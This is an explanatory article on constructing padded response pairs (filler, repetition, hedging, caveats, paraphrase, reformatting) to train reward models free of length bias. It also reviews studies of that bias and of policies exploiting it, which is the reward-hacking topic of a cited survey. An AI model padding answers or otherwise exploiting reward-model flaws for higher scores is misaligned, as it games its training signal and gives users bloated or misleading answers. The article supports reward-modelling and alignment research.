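# Padded response pairs for training reward models that ignore length

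## What is a padded response pair, and why train a reward model on one?

A padded response pair is a training example for a reward model, the component that scores a language model's answers in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The pair contains two responses, one of which an editor, usually another language model, has lengthened without adding information. For example, if a user asks which planet is the largest in the solar system, a short correct answer is "Jupiter is the largest planet in the solar system." A padded version is "That is a question many people ask. Jupiter is the largest planet in the solar system. It is worth keeping this in mind when thinking about the planets." The padded version is three times as long but contains no more information. A reward model with length bias, the tendency to score longer responses higher when they are no better, will give it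 the higher score.

The nine-word answer is the base response and the longer text is the padded response. Padding families include empty sentences, repetition, redundant caveats, hedging and restating the question. Developers give the pair a tie label (neither response is better) or a loss label (the padded response is worse), then train the reward model on it so that the extra words no longer raise the score. Some developers pair the padded response with a different answer to the same prompt instead of its base response.

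### How a reward model learns from comparisons

A reward model takes a prompt x and a response y and returns a single number, r(x, y). Nobody knows what number a good answer deserves, so the training data consist of comparisons: a prompt, two responses, and a label recording which one a person or an automated judge preferred. The Bradley-Terry formula, a 1952 model of paired comparisons, connects the labels to the scores:

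P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three gives 95%. Training adjusts the model's parameters to make the recorded preferences more probable, by lowering the loss −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) for each pair. *Loose lips sink ships* (Shen, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) used this loss in an early study of length bias. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores. The label doesn't record why a response was preferred, so the loss treats a response that won because it was correct the same as one that won because it was long.

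The trained reward model then replaces the human judges. In reinforcement learning, the policy (the language model under training) generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation makes high-scoring responses more probable. Shen and colleagues maximise the average of r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)), where π is the policy, π₀ is the model it started from, and β controls how strongly the policy is penalised for moving away from π₀. In best-of-N selection, the policy generates N responses to a prompt and the developer keeps the one that the reward model scores highest, without changing the policy's weights.

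Both procedures search for high scores, so a very small error in the reward model can decide the outcome. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) gives an example with two answers to the question of why leaves change colour in autumn. One is short and correct, while the other is long, has bold text, and invents an "autumn hormone". FsfairX, an openly available reward model, scored the wrong answer at −3.0312 and the right one at −3.0468. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that difference amounts to only a 50.4% preference for the wrong answer, but best-of-N selection between these two would return it every time.

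### Why length gets into the score

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes how longer responses often win in preference data and reward models learn this pattern. Some of those wins are deserved, since a fuller answer often contains more of what the user wanted. But *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens* (Kim, Oh and Lee, 2025) cites earlier findings that both human annotators and models often choose the longer text even when the content is the same.

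As a toy example, suppose a reward model scored responses using only their useful content c and length ℓ, with r = a·c + b·ℓ. The score difference between two responses would then be aΔc + bΔℓ. If longer responses always carried proportionally more content, so that Δℓ = kΔc, this difference would be (a + bk)Δc. The training loss would depend only on the sum a + bk, so a model that scored only length could fit the data as well as one that scored only content.

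In real preference data, length and quality are imperfectly correlated, which in principle leaves some room to tell them apart. But a network can detect length far more easily than it can judge content, so it can learn to rely on length instead. Where annotators favoured long text, more data of the same kind would not help, because a positive b predicts their labels better.

In a padded pair, Δc is zero, so the score difference is bΔℓ. A tie label therefore pushes b towards zero and leaves a unchanged, while a loss label for the padded response pushes b towards negative values. The label comes from how the pair was built rather than from annotators' preferences, so it can contradict a habit that annotators share.

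To show the shortcut in practice, Shen and colleagues trained an ordinary reward model on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogues and used it to score 4,000 outputs of a fine-tuned language model. The scores rose strongly with length, but we can't tell from this correlation alone how much of the rise came from longer outputs being better.

### Content and length as separate causes

Reward modelling is usually described as a chain in which a prompt leads to a response and the response leads to a reward. Kim and colleagues use a causal graph that adds two variables between the prompt and the response, the response's content (what it conveys) and its length. The prompt affects both variables, which may influence each other and together determine the response. The reward depends on the response. Length bias is the part of the reward that changes when length changes and content stays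 the same.

Natural comparisons are so uninformative because content and length vary together. Kim and colleagues describe this geometrically. On a plot of responses by content and length, the ones that models actually write lie on a narrow surface, and moving along it towards greater length also changes the content. Adding "Answer in 5 words" to a prompt has the same problem, because the instruction can change what the answer conveys as well as its length. A padded response can separate the effects of content and length because it can lie off the surface, with the content of a nine-word answer and the length of a paragraph. This difference from natural responses is also a reason to doubt that the training will carry over to natural verbosity, the excess length that a policy produces by itself, since a policy's own outputs lie on the surface by definition.

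Kim and colleagues call their edited responses "counterfactual", a term from Judea Pearl's ranking of causal questions. The associational question is whether longer responses tend to score higher. The interventional question is what happens to scores if someone makes responses longer. The counterfactual question is what a particular response would have scored if it had conveyed the same thing at a different length. In medicine, counterfactual questions usually can't be answered, because no patient can both take a drug and not take it. With text, an editor can write the second version and the reward model can score both. This reasoning holds only if the edit leaves the content unchanged, which Kim and colleagues list among their assumptions and test with a classifier.

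They also used such edits to diagnose a reward model built on OpenLLaMA-3B, a small open language model. For each of 49,861 comparisons, they used several rewrites that changed a response's length but kept its meaning, and counted how often the reward model's ranking reversed. In 47.43% of the comparisons, more than half of the rewrites reversed it. They had drawn only on comparisons in which the label favoured the longer response and the two lengths clearly differed, so this figure is not an estimate for preference data in general. For most comparisons, either nearly all of the rewrites reversed the ranking or nearly none did, so the reversals were not random noise.

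Shinoda and colleagues test a similar counterfactual without changing the text. They find the neurons in a reward model whose activity varies with length and four other surface features, fix those neurons at their median values, and compute the score. On FsfairX this hardly helped with length, as accuracy on comparisons where the shorter response was better went from 77.93% to 78.02%.

### What length invariance asks for

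A reward model is length-invariant if adding words without information leaves the reward unchanged. If ỹ is a padded version of y, then r(x, ỹ) ≈ r(x, y). Kim and colleagues set two conditions: the reward should barely change with length, and it should still change with content. The second is needed because a model that gave every response the same score would meet the first but be useless. Their appendix also has a weaker version, which amounts to requiring that the largest effect of length be no bigger than the smallest effect of content.

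Ignoring length is different from preferring short answers. The simplest correction for length bias subtracts a penalty for every character, r(x, y) − α|y|. With α = 0.001, the value that Shinoda and colleagues tested, 500 extra characters lower the score by half a point, whether they are filler or necessary explanation. A length-invariant model would not lower the score for filler and would credit the explanation according to its value.

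A reward model's bias can reverse while its overall accuracy barely changes. RM-Bench, a test set for reward models, has an Easy split, in which the better response is also the more elaborately styled one, and a Hard split, in which it is the plainer one. Shinoda and colleagues found that the reward model FsfairX scored 88.43% on Easy and 49.82% on Hard. They then applied a published correction that estimates the effect of length by regression and subtracts it, and the scores became 59.64% and 80.07%. The model had gone from favouring elaborate responses to favouring plain ones, but its overall accuracy only went from 71.33% to 71.28%.

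Even a reward that ignored length perfectly could have other faults. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) argue that correcting a single bias redirects optimisation pressure.

### Do recent reward models still have the bias?

Reward models still have a length bias, though in several of them it now favours shorter responses, at least on mathematics. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. For each problem, they collected a correct solution (171 words on average) and an incorrect one (184 words), both written by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, then had the same model rewrite the correct solution at greater length (477 words). They measured how often each reward model scored the correct solution above the incorrect one. If length made no difference, this rate would be the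 same whether the correct solution was concise or verbose.

The table gives those rates and two correlations between reward and length from the same paper. The "within-prompt" column compares 64 sampled responses to the same GSM8K problem, the kind of comparison best-of-N selection makes. The "pooled" column mixes all prompts in RewardBench2, a general test set.

| Reward model | Concise correct answer wins | Verbose correct answer wins | Correlation, pooled | Correlation, within-prompt |
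|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (OpenAssistant, 2023) | 49.5% | 83.7% | 0.61 | 0.297 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 0.47 | −0.024 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 0.30 | −0.005 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 0.27 | 0.022 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 0.37 | 0.030 |

DeBERTa, the oldest of the five models, shows classic length bias. It performed at chance when the solutions had similar lengths and scored well only when the correct solution was also the longer one. The four newer models lost between 7 and 25 points when the correct solution was made verbose. Fein and colleagues attribute this to overcorrection, because the developers of these models had curated their training data to remove the preference for long responses.

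That is probably partly right, but the test doesn't isolate the effect of length. The rewriting prompt asked for more explanation, more detail and additional context, so the verbose solutions contain more than padding, and an 8-billion-parameter model that adds 300 words to an arithmetic solution may well add mistakes. Penalizing such mistakes would not be a bias. Fein and colleagues restored much of the lost accuracy by removing one direction from the reward model's internal representation (AllenAI-Llama-8B went from 56.2% to 75.5%). However, they had computed that direction from the same kind of verbose and concise solutions, so it would also reflect anything else the rewrites had in common.

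Reward models still seem to favour longer responses in open-ended conversation. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BiasReducer*, built a test from human votes on chatbot answers, keeping pairs in which people had voted against the longer or more heavily formatted response. Five unmodified reward models agreed with the voters between 20.3% and 50.7% of the time, and four of the five scored below chance. One of them, at 22.9%, was Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-1.7B, which is closely related to the two Skywork-Qwen models that penalised long maths solutions. Whether a model favours or penalises length evidently depends on the kind of prompt as well as on the model. The figures overstate the bias somewhat, because individual votes are noisy and a set chosen in this way will include pairs where the longer answer was better. They also don't separate the effect of length from that of formatting.

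A good result on one benchmark is weak evidence that a reward model ignores length. On RewardBench, an older general test set, Shinoda and colleagues found that FsfairX picked the better response 95.14% of the time when it was longer and 77.93% when it was shorter. INF-ORM, a reward model with 70 billion parameters, scored 96.72% and 95.70%, a gap of only about one point. But on RM-Bench, INF-ORM scored 92.76% on the Easy split and 52.40% on the Hard split.

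The pooled correlations in the table are all positive, but this doesn't necessarily contradict the maths results, because pooling mixes prompts that call for long answers with prompts that do not, and a longer response may deserve its higher score. The within-prompt correlations are harder to reconcile with the maths results. AllenAI-Llama-8B lost 25 points when an editor made the correct solution longer, yet its scores had almost no relation to length (0.030) among solutions written by a small policy. This may be only because sampled solutions to one problem differ much less in length than a solution and its threefold expansion. Reward models may also respond differently to length that an editor adds and length that a policy produces, in which case a reward model could learn to ignore the first and still reward the second.

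## How is each kind of padding built?

Kim and colleagues published the most detailed procedure of the studies discussed here. They had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, rewrite responses under six sets of instructions. Five sets each cover one technique: filler sentences, redundant phrases, redundant sentences, paraphrase or changes of format. The sixth asks for a combination. The instructions don't cover redundant caveats, hedging or restatement of the question, but an editor can add these in much the same way.

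To compare the families, take the question "Which planet is the largest in the solar system, and how massive is it?" and this 18-word base response:

> Jupiter is the largest planet in the solar system. Its mass is about 318 times that of Earth.

Each padded version below has 45 words, two and a half times as many as the base response. The base response has a little over 20 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), and the padded versions have between 50 and 65. These examples are illustrations, not output from any of the studies.

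### Adding whole sentences

Filler sentences keep an answer flowing or set its tone but tell the reader nothing. They can go before the answer, between its sentences or after it, and the original text stays as it was:

> That is an interesting question. Jupiter is the largest planet in the solar system. There is also something else to mention here. Its mass is about 318 times that of Earth. I hope that this information is useful for whatever you are working on today.

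Filler doesn't depend on the subject, so a script can insert sentences from a stock list wherever a sentence ends, but a reward model could learn to recognise the list. A language model writes more varied filler but follows the rule less strictly. When Kim and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to add filler to an answer about a musician's albums, it mostly attached stock openings to existing sentences, as in "It's fascinating to think that he has been active". The result is hard to distinguish from the redundant-phrase family.

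Repeated sentences state something that the answer has already stated. The simplest way to produce them is to copy. *BabelJudge* (2026), a test of language models that act as judges of other models' answers, appends repeated sentences to a response, and a severity setting determines how many. The code only has to find where sentences end, so it runs unchanged in every language that the test covers. But a reward model could learn to spot exact copies without learning anything about redundancy in general, which is a reason to have a language model reword the repetition:

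> Jupiter is the largest planet in the solar system. Its mass is about 318 times that of Earth. In other words, no planet in the solar system is larger than Jupiter. Earth would need about 318 times its present mass to match Jupiter's.

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) used an early version of this edit on 23 answers that contained lists. GPT-4 reworded each list without adding information, and the reworded copy was placed before the original. All the judges sometimes preferred the padded answer, though GPT-4 did so much less often than the others. The same judges correctly declared a tie between two identical answers, so they could recognise equal content when the wording was the same.

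Rewording can also change the meaning slightly. One of Kim and colleagues' prompts includes an example edit that adds a sentence after "AI improves efficiency in data processing". The added sentence begins "In other words" and describes the processing as "faster and more effective". The original didn't mention speed, which is only one kind of efficiency.

Restatement of the question normally goes at the start:

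> In your question, you ask which planet is the largest in the solar system, and you would also like to know how massive that planet actually is. Jupiter is the largest planet in the solar system. Its mass is about 318 times that of Earth.

A template can paste the user's question after the words "You asked", but turning the question into a natural sentence usually takes a language model. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025), a study of five biases in reward models and judges, uses a related edit. It produces sycophantic responses by telling GPT-4o to validate the user's perspective and mirror the user's language. The mirroring resembles restatement, but the validation is a separate change, so a reward model trained on such edits would learn about flattery as well as length. An edit meant only as padding should repeat the question without praising or endorsing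 it.

A redundant caveat warns about a limit that the question or the answer has already made clear:

> Jupiter is the largest planet in the solar system. Its mass is about 318 times that of Earth. Please note that the figure for mass is approximate. Do not treat it as an exact value. This answer applies only to planets in the solar system.

Here the word "about" had already marked the figure as approximate, and the question was only about the solar system. The editor has to apply this test every time, because many caveats are useful. "Check with a doctor before combining these medicines" may be the most important sentence in an answer. A template that added a general warning to every response would sometimes add one that the base response needed, which would make the padded version better. So the editor must read the answer before writing the caveat, which in practice calls for a language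 model. *DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction when removing text. Its rules for shortening code comments delete obvious or wordy comments but keep warnings and notes about edge cases.

### Adding words inside sentences

Redundant phrases, or pleonasms, leave the number of sentences unchanged and swell each one from within:

> Jupiter is the largest and biggest planet of all the planets that exist within the solar system as a whole. In terms of its total overall mass, its mass is about 318 times as great as the mass of the planet Earth, our home planet.

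Kim and colleagues define this kind of padding with the sentence "We are currently in the present moment." In their answer about the musician, "since the 1970s" became "since the decade of the 1970s". A language model writes the padding because a suitable phrase depends on the words around it, and a template could make only a few fixed substitutions.

Some prompts ask for both phrases and sentences. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025), another study of language models as judges, the additions must be relevant to the topic but semantically redundant. The prompt tells the editor not to add new information, change the style, answer further questions, or explain the expansion. The last rule keeps remarks about the editing out of the padded response.

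Hedging adds expressions of uncertainty around the claims in an answer:

> Jupiter is, as far as anyone can tell, the largest planet in the solar system. Its mass is probably somewhere in the region of about 318 times that of Earth, more or less, although it is always hard to be completely sure about such things.

Some of these additions, such as "somewhere in the region of" and "more or less", are harmless because they only repeat what "about" already conveyed. But "as far as anyone can tell" casts doubt on something that nobody doubts, and a reader who took it seriously would be less certain than after reading the base response. This version therefore has different content, and a lower score from a reward model could be correct. A stricter rule would allow hedges only on claims that the base response already marks as uncertain. That leaves very little room for padding in a short factual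 answer, and the example above could not have reached 45 words under that rule.

In Bharadwaj and colleagues' study, the edit closest to padding is meant to make a response vague. They prompt GPT-4o to make the response more general, so that it touches briefly on many aspects of a topic without giving enough detail about any of them. In their example, an answer that explained how exercise lowers the risk of diabetes becomes a series of broad statements, such as that exercise "supports health". This edit removes information, so it doesn't produce a padded response, though it may be a good way to teach a reward model to value specific answers.

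### Rewriting the whole answer

A wordier paraphrase replaces every sentence, so there is no particular place where the padding goes:

> Of the planets that travel around the Sun, the one that exceeds every other in size is Jupiter. If you were to compare the amount of matter it contains with the amount in Earth, you would find that Jupiter has about 318 times as much.

Only a language model can pad a response well by paraphrasing it. Kim and colleagues prompt the model to use different words and a different sentence structure while keeping the same core idea. In their example, an eight-word sentence about quantum mechanics becomes eleven words long. Changes of meaning are harder to spot in a paraphrase because it shares hardly any text with the original. With the other kinds of padding, a developer can compare the two versions and see what the editor added.

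The exact wording of the instruction matters a great deal. Bharadwaj and colleagues' prompt for length tells GPT-4o to make the response longer and "change *nothing* else", but it doesn't mention information. Their printed example of verbosity starts with a ten-word sentence on the benefits of exercise. The 41-word version adds jogging, cycling, half an hour of activity a day, resistance training and cortisol. The prose is ugly, but someone who wanted advice on exercise would learn more from it. If their training examples look like this, a reward model trained on them to penalize the longer version is partly learning to penalize detail.

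Changes of format turn prose into lists, headings and labels:

> Key facts about the largest planet
>
> - Name of the planet: Jupiter
> - Position by size: the largest planet in the solar system
> - Mass compared with that of Earth: about 318 times as great
>
> Summary of these key facts
>
> - Largest planet: Jupiter
> - Mass: about 318 times Earth's

The first heading and its list come to 32 words. Reaching 45 required a summary, which repeats the same content in another layout. Format changes add little length, and they introduce a second variable, since reward models may favour or penalise lists regardless of length. Kim and colleagues' prompt for format changes also allows a shift between academic and conversational style, but it requires facts, names, numbers and key claims to stay the same. Code can strip headings and bullet points from a response, but dividing prose back into sensible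 points requires a language model.

### How long should the padded version be?

Kim and colleagues took the target length from the other response in the comparison. They divided responses by length into five bins, with a similar number of responses in each, and treated two responses in the same bin as equally long.

| Length in tokens | Bin |
|---|---|
| 1 to 41 | Very short |
| 41 to 98 | Short |
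| 98 to 204 | Medium |
| 204 to 377 | Long |
| 377 to 5,220 | Very long |

They started with 699,000 comparisons that the RLHFlow project had assembled from seven sources. They kept the comparisons that the longer response had won and whose two responses fell one, two or three bins apart. This left 225,358, from which they drew 50,000 at random. GPT-4o-mini then rewrote responses from these pairs, with the other response's bin as the target. The prompt gave that bin's limits in tokens.

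The preferred response was always the longer one in these comparisons, so matching lengths meant either padding the rejected response or trimming the preferred one. For example, if the preferred response is medium and the rejected one is short, the editor can lengthen the rejected one to medium. The two are then about equally long, so length can no longer explain why one is better. The roughly 474,000 content-preserving variants therefore include shortened responses as well as padded ones.

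The lengths match only loosely. Responses of 98 and 203 tokens share a bin, although one is about twice as long. The top bin is far wider, but Kim and colleagues point out that only about 5.6% of responses exceed 512 tokens.

The editor may also often have missed its target length. The prompts call for a response 40% longer whenever the target bin is higher, and then for further changes until the length falls within the range. A 40% increase brings the Jupiter answer to about 25 words, which is still very short. For a pair three bins apart, a very short response has to grow at least fivefold to count as long, which an editor can hardly manage without tedious repetition or new facts. Kim and colleagues print two rewrites of the musician answer in full. The original has 49 words, the paraphrase 42 and the reformatted version 54, so all three probably belong in the short bin. Their filter then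 checked whether the rewrites kept the meaning, not whether they had the right length. A developer who reuses the method should count the tokens in each rewrite and discard those that miss the range.

Bharadwaj and colleagues set no target length for the padded response. For training, they padded the rejected response and left the preferred one unchanged, so the padded response could end up longer or shorter than the other. It is unclear how they chose which pairs to pad for length. They say they padded only pairs in which neither response shows the bias, but they count the longer of two responses as verbose, so only pairs of equal length would qualify.

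Both teams cut off their training inputs at 512 tokens, so if an editor puts all its padding at the end of a very long response, the padding may never reach the reward model.

### How many versions, and of which kinds?

Running Kim and colleagues' six prompts once on a response produces eight versions, one for each single technique and three from the combination prompt. Doing this for both responses in 50,000 pairs would produce 800,000 versions, but the actual total is 474,000, or between nine and ten per pair. With several versions of a response, researchers can check whether a reward model reacts to length in general or to one odd rewrite. But the versions of a response all share its content, so the 474,000 variants cover no more subject matter than the 100,000 original responses.

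Other projects use far fewer. DynaCF allows at most four variants per response, or six for code, because the reward model must score each one during training. Bharadwaj and colleagues trained on only 1,000 rewritten examples for length.

A developer who wants to know the effect of one family of padding needs a training set with only that family in it. For general use, a mixture seems safer, because a reward model trained only on reworded repetition might learn only to penalise the phrase "in other words". Kim and colleagues mix families across their dataset, and their combination prompt also mixes them within a single response. Bharadwaj and colleagues mixed biases rather than families of padding, with 500 examples each for length, jargon and vagueness, and all of their length examples came from the same one-line instruction.

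A dataset of padded pairs also needs pairs in which the longer response is more complete. *Judging the Judges* (2026), which tests ways of correcting bias in language-model judges, uses both kinds, with some responses expanded with filler and others truncated. Three of its five judges preferred the expanded responses, yet all five usually chose the complete answer over the truncated one, with accuracy between 0.88 and 1.00. Both kinds are needed because the truncated pairs alone would not have revealed the bias, and a judge that always preferred the shorter text would have scored very well on the filler pairs alone.

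Kim and colleagues' counterpart holds length fixed and changes the content. GPT-4o-mini removed necessary details and filled the gap with empty sentences, added examples, replaced facts, or exchanged figurative for literal language, while keeping the response in its original length bin. In the musician answer, for instance, the fourth studio album became the fifth. This produced about 471,000 more variants. Training on these unpadded variants is meant to keep the reward model sensitive to content, while the padded responses discourage it from relying on length.

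### Where does the base response come from?

Kim and colleagues, Bharadwaj and colleagues and the DynaCF team all built their training edits from existing preference datasets. These datasets are convenient because the developer can prepare every edit before training starts, and because they record which of two answers people preferred. The developer needs that record only when the padded response will be compared with a different answer. If it will be compared with its own base response, the developer already knows how the two differ, so any text can serve as the base, including fresh samples from the policy.

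Samples from the policy have the advantage of being the kind of text the reward model will have to score. But the policy changes during reinforcement learning, so the developer would need to draw and pad new samples from time to time.

A language-model editor leaves traces of its own style, whatever the source of the base response. Bharadwaj and colleagues addressed this in their tests with a published method called RATE. GPT-4o first rewrites a response to make it longer, then rewrites the long version to make it shorter. The test compares these two rewrites and leaves out the original, so the words GPT-4o tends to use should appear in both texts. Their training pairs lack this safeguard because the preferred response is unedited and GPT-4o produced the rejected one. A reward model could therefore lower its loss by penalising GPT-4o's style.

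### Building the pair by deletion

An editor can also work in reverse, deleting what is redundant from a long answer. The original is then the padded response, and the trimmed text is the base. If the policy wrote the long answer, the excess words are its own rather than an editor's imitation, which affects whether the training carries over to natural verbosity.

DynaCF uses detailed deletion rules that run as code, without a language model. For ordinary conversation, the rules remove repeated sentences, redundant summaries and filler phrases, strip out list formatting and headings, and replace flattering or formulaic wording with neutral wording. They shorten a response for length only if it is much longer than the other response in the pair. For mathematics, they drop greetings and introductions but keep the numbers, equations and reasoning steps. For code, they cut back the surrounding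 explanation, phrases such as "here is the solution" and unsupported claims about efficiency.

Liu and colleagues apply these rules to the preferred responses in HelpSteer3, a dataset of human preferences, and not to a policy's output. They also don't train on the trimmed responses as labelled examples. They use them to measure how much the reward model's score depends on surface features, and they give less weight to the comparisons where it depends on them heavily. But nothing in the rules is specific to that purpose, and a developer could run them on answers sampled from a policy. Suppose it had produced this one:

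> Great question! The largest planet in the solar system is Jupiter. Jupiter's mass is about 318 times that of Earth, which makes it more massive than all the other planets combined. So, to sum up, Jupiter is the largest planet in the solar system.

Deleting the opening exclamation and the closing summary removes 15 of the 44 words and loses no information. The comparison with the other planets is harder to classify because the user didn't ask for it, but it is true and appears nowhere else in the answer. An editor who removes only redundant text therefore has to keep it. If the editor deleted it, the longer response would contain more information than the shorter one, and the pair would differ in more than length. Deletion can therefore capture a policy's repetition and filler, but not its habit of adding correct details that nobody requested.

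## How can one check that the padding added length and nothing else?

A tie label means that two responses are equally good, so it is false if the editor changed the quality of the answer while lengthening it. In the toy reward model r = a·c + b·ℓ, where c is useful content and ℓ is length, a tie label affects only b as long as the padding adds no content. But if the editor also adds a little content, so that Δc = kΔℓ, the score difference becomes (ak + b)Δℓ. Training can bring this difference to zero to fit the tie label by setting b = −ak, which penalizes length, or by lowering a, which gives less credit for content.

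If the editor improved answers as often as it damaged them, the errors would not push b in either direction. They would still lower a, because the reward model would learn to give the same score to answers of different quality.

Padding always adds particular words along with length. *Compared to What?* (2026), a study of experiments that edit prompts, calls any such edit a compound treatment, because it combines the variable of interest with the wording used to change it. A more realistic aim is to add nothing that ought to change the score. *VoirDire* (2026), which deals with language models as judges, analyses edits that fall short of this aim and concludes that checks should keep accidental changes small relative to the intended one, but don't have to remove every error.

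### How each family can change the content

The table lists a typical failure for each padding family. The examples for filler and repetition come from Kim and colleagues' rewrites of the answer about a musician's albums, and the others are illustrations.

| Padding family | What can change | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Filler | Emphasis | "You're right" becomes "You're absolutely right" |
| Repetition | The restatement goes further than the original | A sentence about sales gains "showcasing his enduring popularity and influence" |
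| Restating the question | The answer accepts something the user had left open | "Does this drug help?" becomes "You ask why this drug helps" |
| Redundant caveat | The warning turns out to be useful, or casts needless doubt | "Check with a doctor first" |
| Redundant phrases | Strength of a claim | "Large" becomes "very large" |
| Hedging | Confidence | "Reduces stress" becomes "may reduce stress" |
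| Paraphrase | Almost anything | "Can cause" becomes "causes" |
| Change of format | Links between statements | Two bullet points replace a sentence with "because" |

Bharadwaj and colleagues' padded sentence about exercise has several of these failures, since it both adds facts and weakens the original claim. The base response states that regular exercise "improves cardiovascular health, strengthens muscles, and reduces stress". In the longer version, people who jog or cycle for at least 30 minutes daily "may experience" such benefits.

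The longer version is therefore more specific about what to do but expresses less confidence that it will work. It could also mislead someone who has only ten minutes a day, because it sets a minimum that the base response did not. Neither a tie label nor a loss label is clearly correct for this pair, because the better response depends on what the user needed.

### A filter that learned from the editor's instructions

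Kim and colleagues checked their rewrites with a classifier that reads a prompt and two responses and estimates the probability that the responses mean the same thing. They started from all-mpnet-base-v2, a small open model for comparing sentences, and trained it on about 945,000 pairs of responses. They labelled a pair equivalent if GPT-4o-mini had been instructed to change the length and keep the content, and different if it had been instructed to change the content and keep the length.

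They trained the classifier on 95% of the pairs and validated it on the other 5%. Then they ran it on the rewrites and kept each length edit that received a probability of at least 0.5. About 472,000 of the 474,000 length edits (99.6%) passed.

The classifier's approval is weak evidence that the edits preserved meaning, mainly because its training labels recorded what GPT-4o-mini had been told to do rather than what it did. If GPT-4o-mini added a fact while padding a response, the training data still labeled that pair equivalent. A classifier that reproduced these labels perfectly would approve every faulty edit. Suppose 10% of the length edits, or about 47,000, had changed the content. The filter removed only about 2,000 edits, so at least about 45,000 faulty ones would have passed.

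In Kim and colleagues' printed examples, an edit meant to preserve content added the clause about the musician's "enduring popularity and influence". Another edit, meant to change content, produced a version of the same answer that ends with "showcasing his enduring influence and popularity in the industry". The classifier would have learned from nearly the same addition with opposite labels.

It could also have separated the two groups without comparing meaning. The length edits were meant to move a response into a different length bin and the content edits to keep it in the same one, so a difference in length would have been a good clue to the label. Validation on the remaining 5% could not expose this shortcut, because those pairs were labeled the same way.

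The filter also had two smaller problems. Kim and colleagues applied it to the same pairs they had trained it on, and the prompt and both responses together had to fit into 512 tokens, so the classifier received only part of each response when both were long. The filter may still have caught some gross mistakes, such as a length edit that looked like a typical change of content.

Any faulty edits that passed the check probably make up a larger share of the final training set than of all the edits that passed, because Kim and colleagues kept only the length edits that reversed a baseline reward model's ranking. A padded response that has gained a fact is more likely to overtake its rival than one that has gained only words. Kim and colleagues estimated from such reversals that 47.43% of comparisons showed length bias, but some of the reversals may have come from changes in content.

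### Comparing the two versions directly

A developer can avoid the circular labels by comparing what the two versions convey. Checking with a set of rules takes the least compute. Liu and colleagues reject an edit if the resulting text is empty or unchanged, or if its token overlap with the original is below 0.55 (0.75 for code). In mathematics and code, the edit must also keep every number.

These rules suit Liu and colleagues' edits, which shorten responses and so mainly risk losing content, but the main risk with padding is adding content. If an editor copied the base response about exercise and added "Jog for 30 minutes a day", every original word would survive. A developer could reverse the rule and flag numbers and names that appear only in the padded version. This would catch "30 minutes" but not a change from "reduces" to "may reduce".

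Two-way entailment can catch both lost and added content. One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. *Propaganda AI* (2025) counts two responses as equivalent only if each entails the other, and uses GPT-4o-mini to judge each direction. In a padded pair, the padded response should entail the base response, which shows that no content was lost, and the base response should entail the padded one, which shows that no content was added.

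| Edit | Padded version entails base response | Base response entails padded version |
|---|---|---|
| Exact repetition | Yes | Yes |
| A new fact | Yes | No |
| A hedge on a firm claim | No | Yes |
| A lost detail | No | Yes |
| Bharadwaj and colleagues' exercise example | No | No |

Entailment must hold in both directions. *BALAR* (2026) uses a looser rule that accepts two answers if at least one entails the other and neither contradicts the other. This suits its purpose, which is to compare a model's answer with a known solution and allow for missing minor details. As a filter for padding, the rule would accept responses that add a fact, add a hedge or lose a detail.

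The judge also needs to see the user's question. *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models to Appropriately Abstain with Semantic Entropy* (2024) makes this point about short answers, and it applies to padding because a restated question follows from the prompt, not from the base response. Filler such as "I hope that this information is useful" adds nothing to the answer, but a strict judge would reject it because it follows from neither the prompt nor the base response. The instructions could tell the judge to ignore remarks about the conversation itself.

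Automatic checks of this kind agree well with people on short texts. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) filters paraphrases of benchmark questions with a language-model judge and an entailment model. Human judgements matched the filter's decisions in 92.4% to 98.0% of cases, depending on the benchmark. A stricter version keeps a paraphrase only if several judge models, such as GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5, all accept it.

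The editor has more opportunities to change something in a long answer. If each sentence independently had a 98% chance of being free of faults, a ten-sentence response would have only an 82% chance. A judge could also overlook one new clause in a long text, so it seems safer to check each sentence of the padded version separately against the question and the whole base response.

Another method is to answer the same questions from each version and compare the answers. A language model writes questions about the padded version, then tries to answer them using only the base response. In the exercise example, "How many minutes a day are recommended?" can be answered from the longer version but not the shorter one, so the padding added a fact. Questions about the base response can expose lost facts in the same way. But the method catches a change only if one of the questions covers it. The answer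 to "Does exercise reduce stress?" might be "yes" for both versions even if they differ in certainty, unless the answer must also state how certain the text is.

Some developers have the language model that edits a response check its own work. The editing prompt in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) instructs the model to improve one attribute of a response and then confirm that all the others are unchanged. This takes little extra effort, but a model that weakens a claim by mistake while editing may well fail to detect the change when checking.

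### Human judgement

Human annotators can check the automatic methods if they are asked a precise question. *Hallucination-R1* (2026), which studies paraphrased questions, told annotators to accept a paraphrase only if it kept all the main entities, relations and conditions, added no new ones, and still called for the same answer. At least three graduate students judged each of 500 pairs, and the majority decided. For padded responses, a developer should add the degree of certainty to that list, because a hedge can change it while leaving every entity and relation in place. Annotators should also judge separately whether the two versions have the same content and which one they prefer.

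People disagree about small changes even when given instructions. In *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026), language models rewrote factual claims in several ways, including by making them more cautious. Annotators judged 81.8% of the rewrites consistent with the original, but their agreement (κ) was only 0.25, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement.

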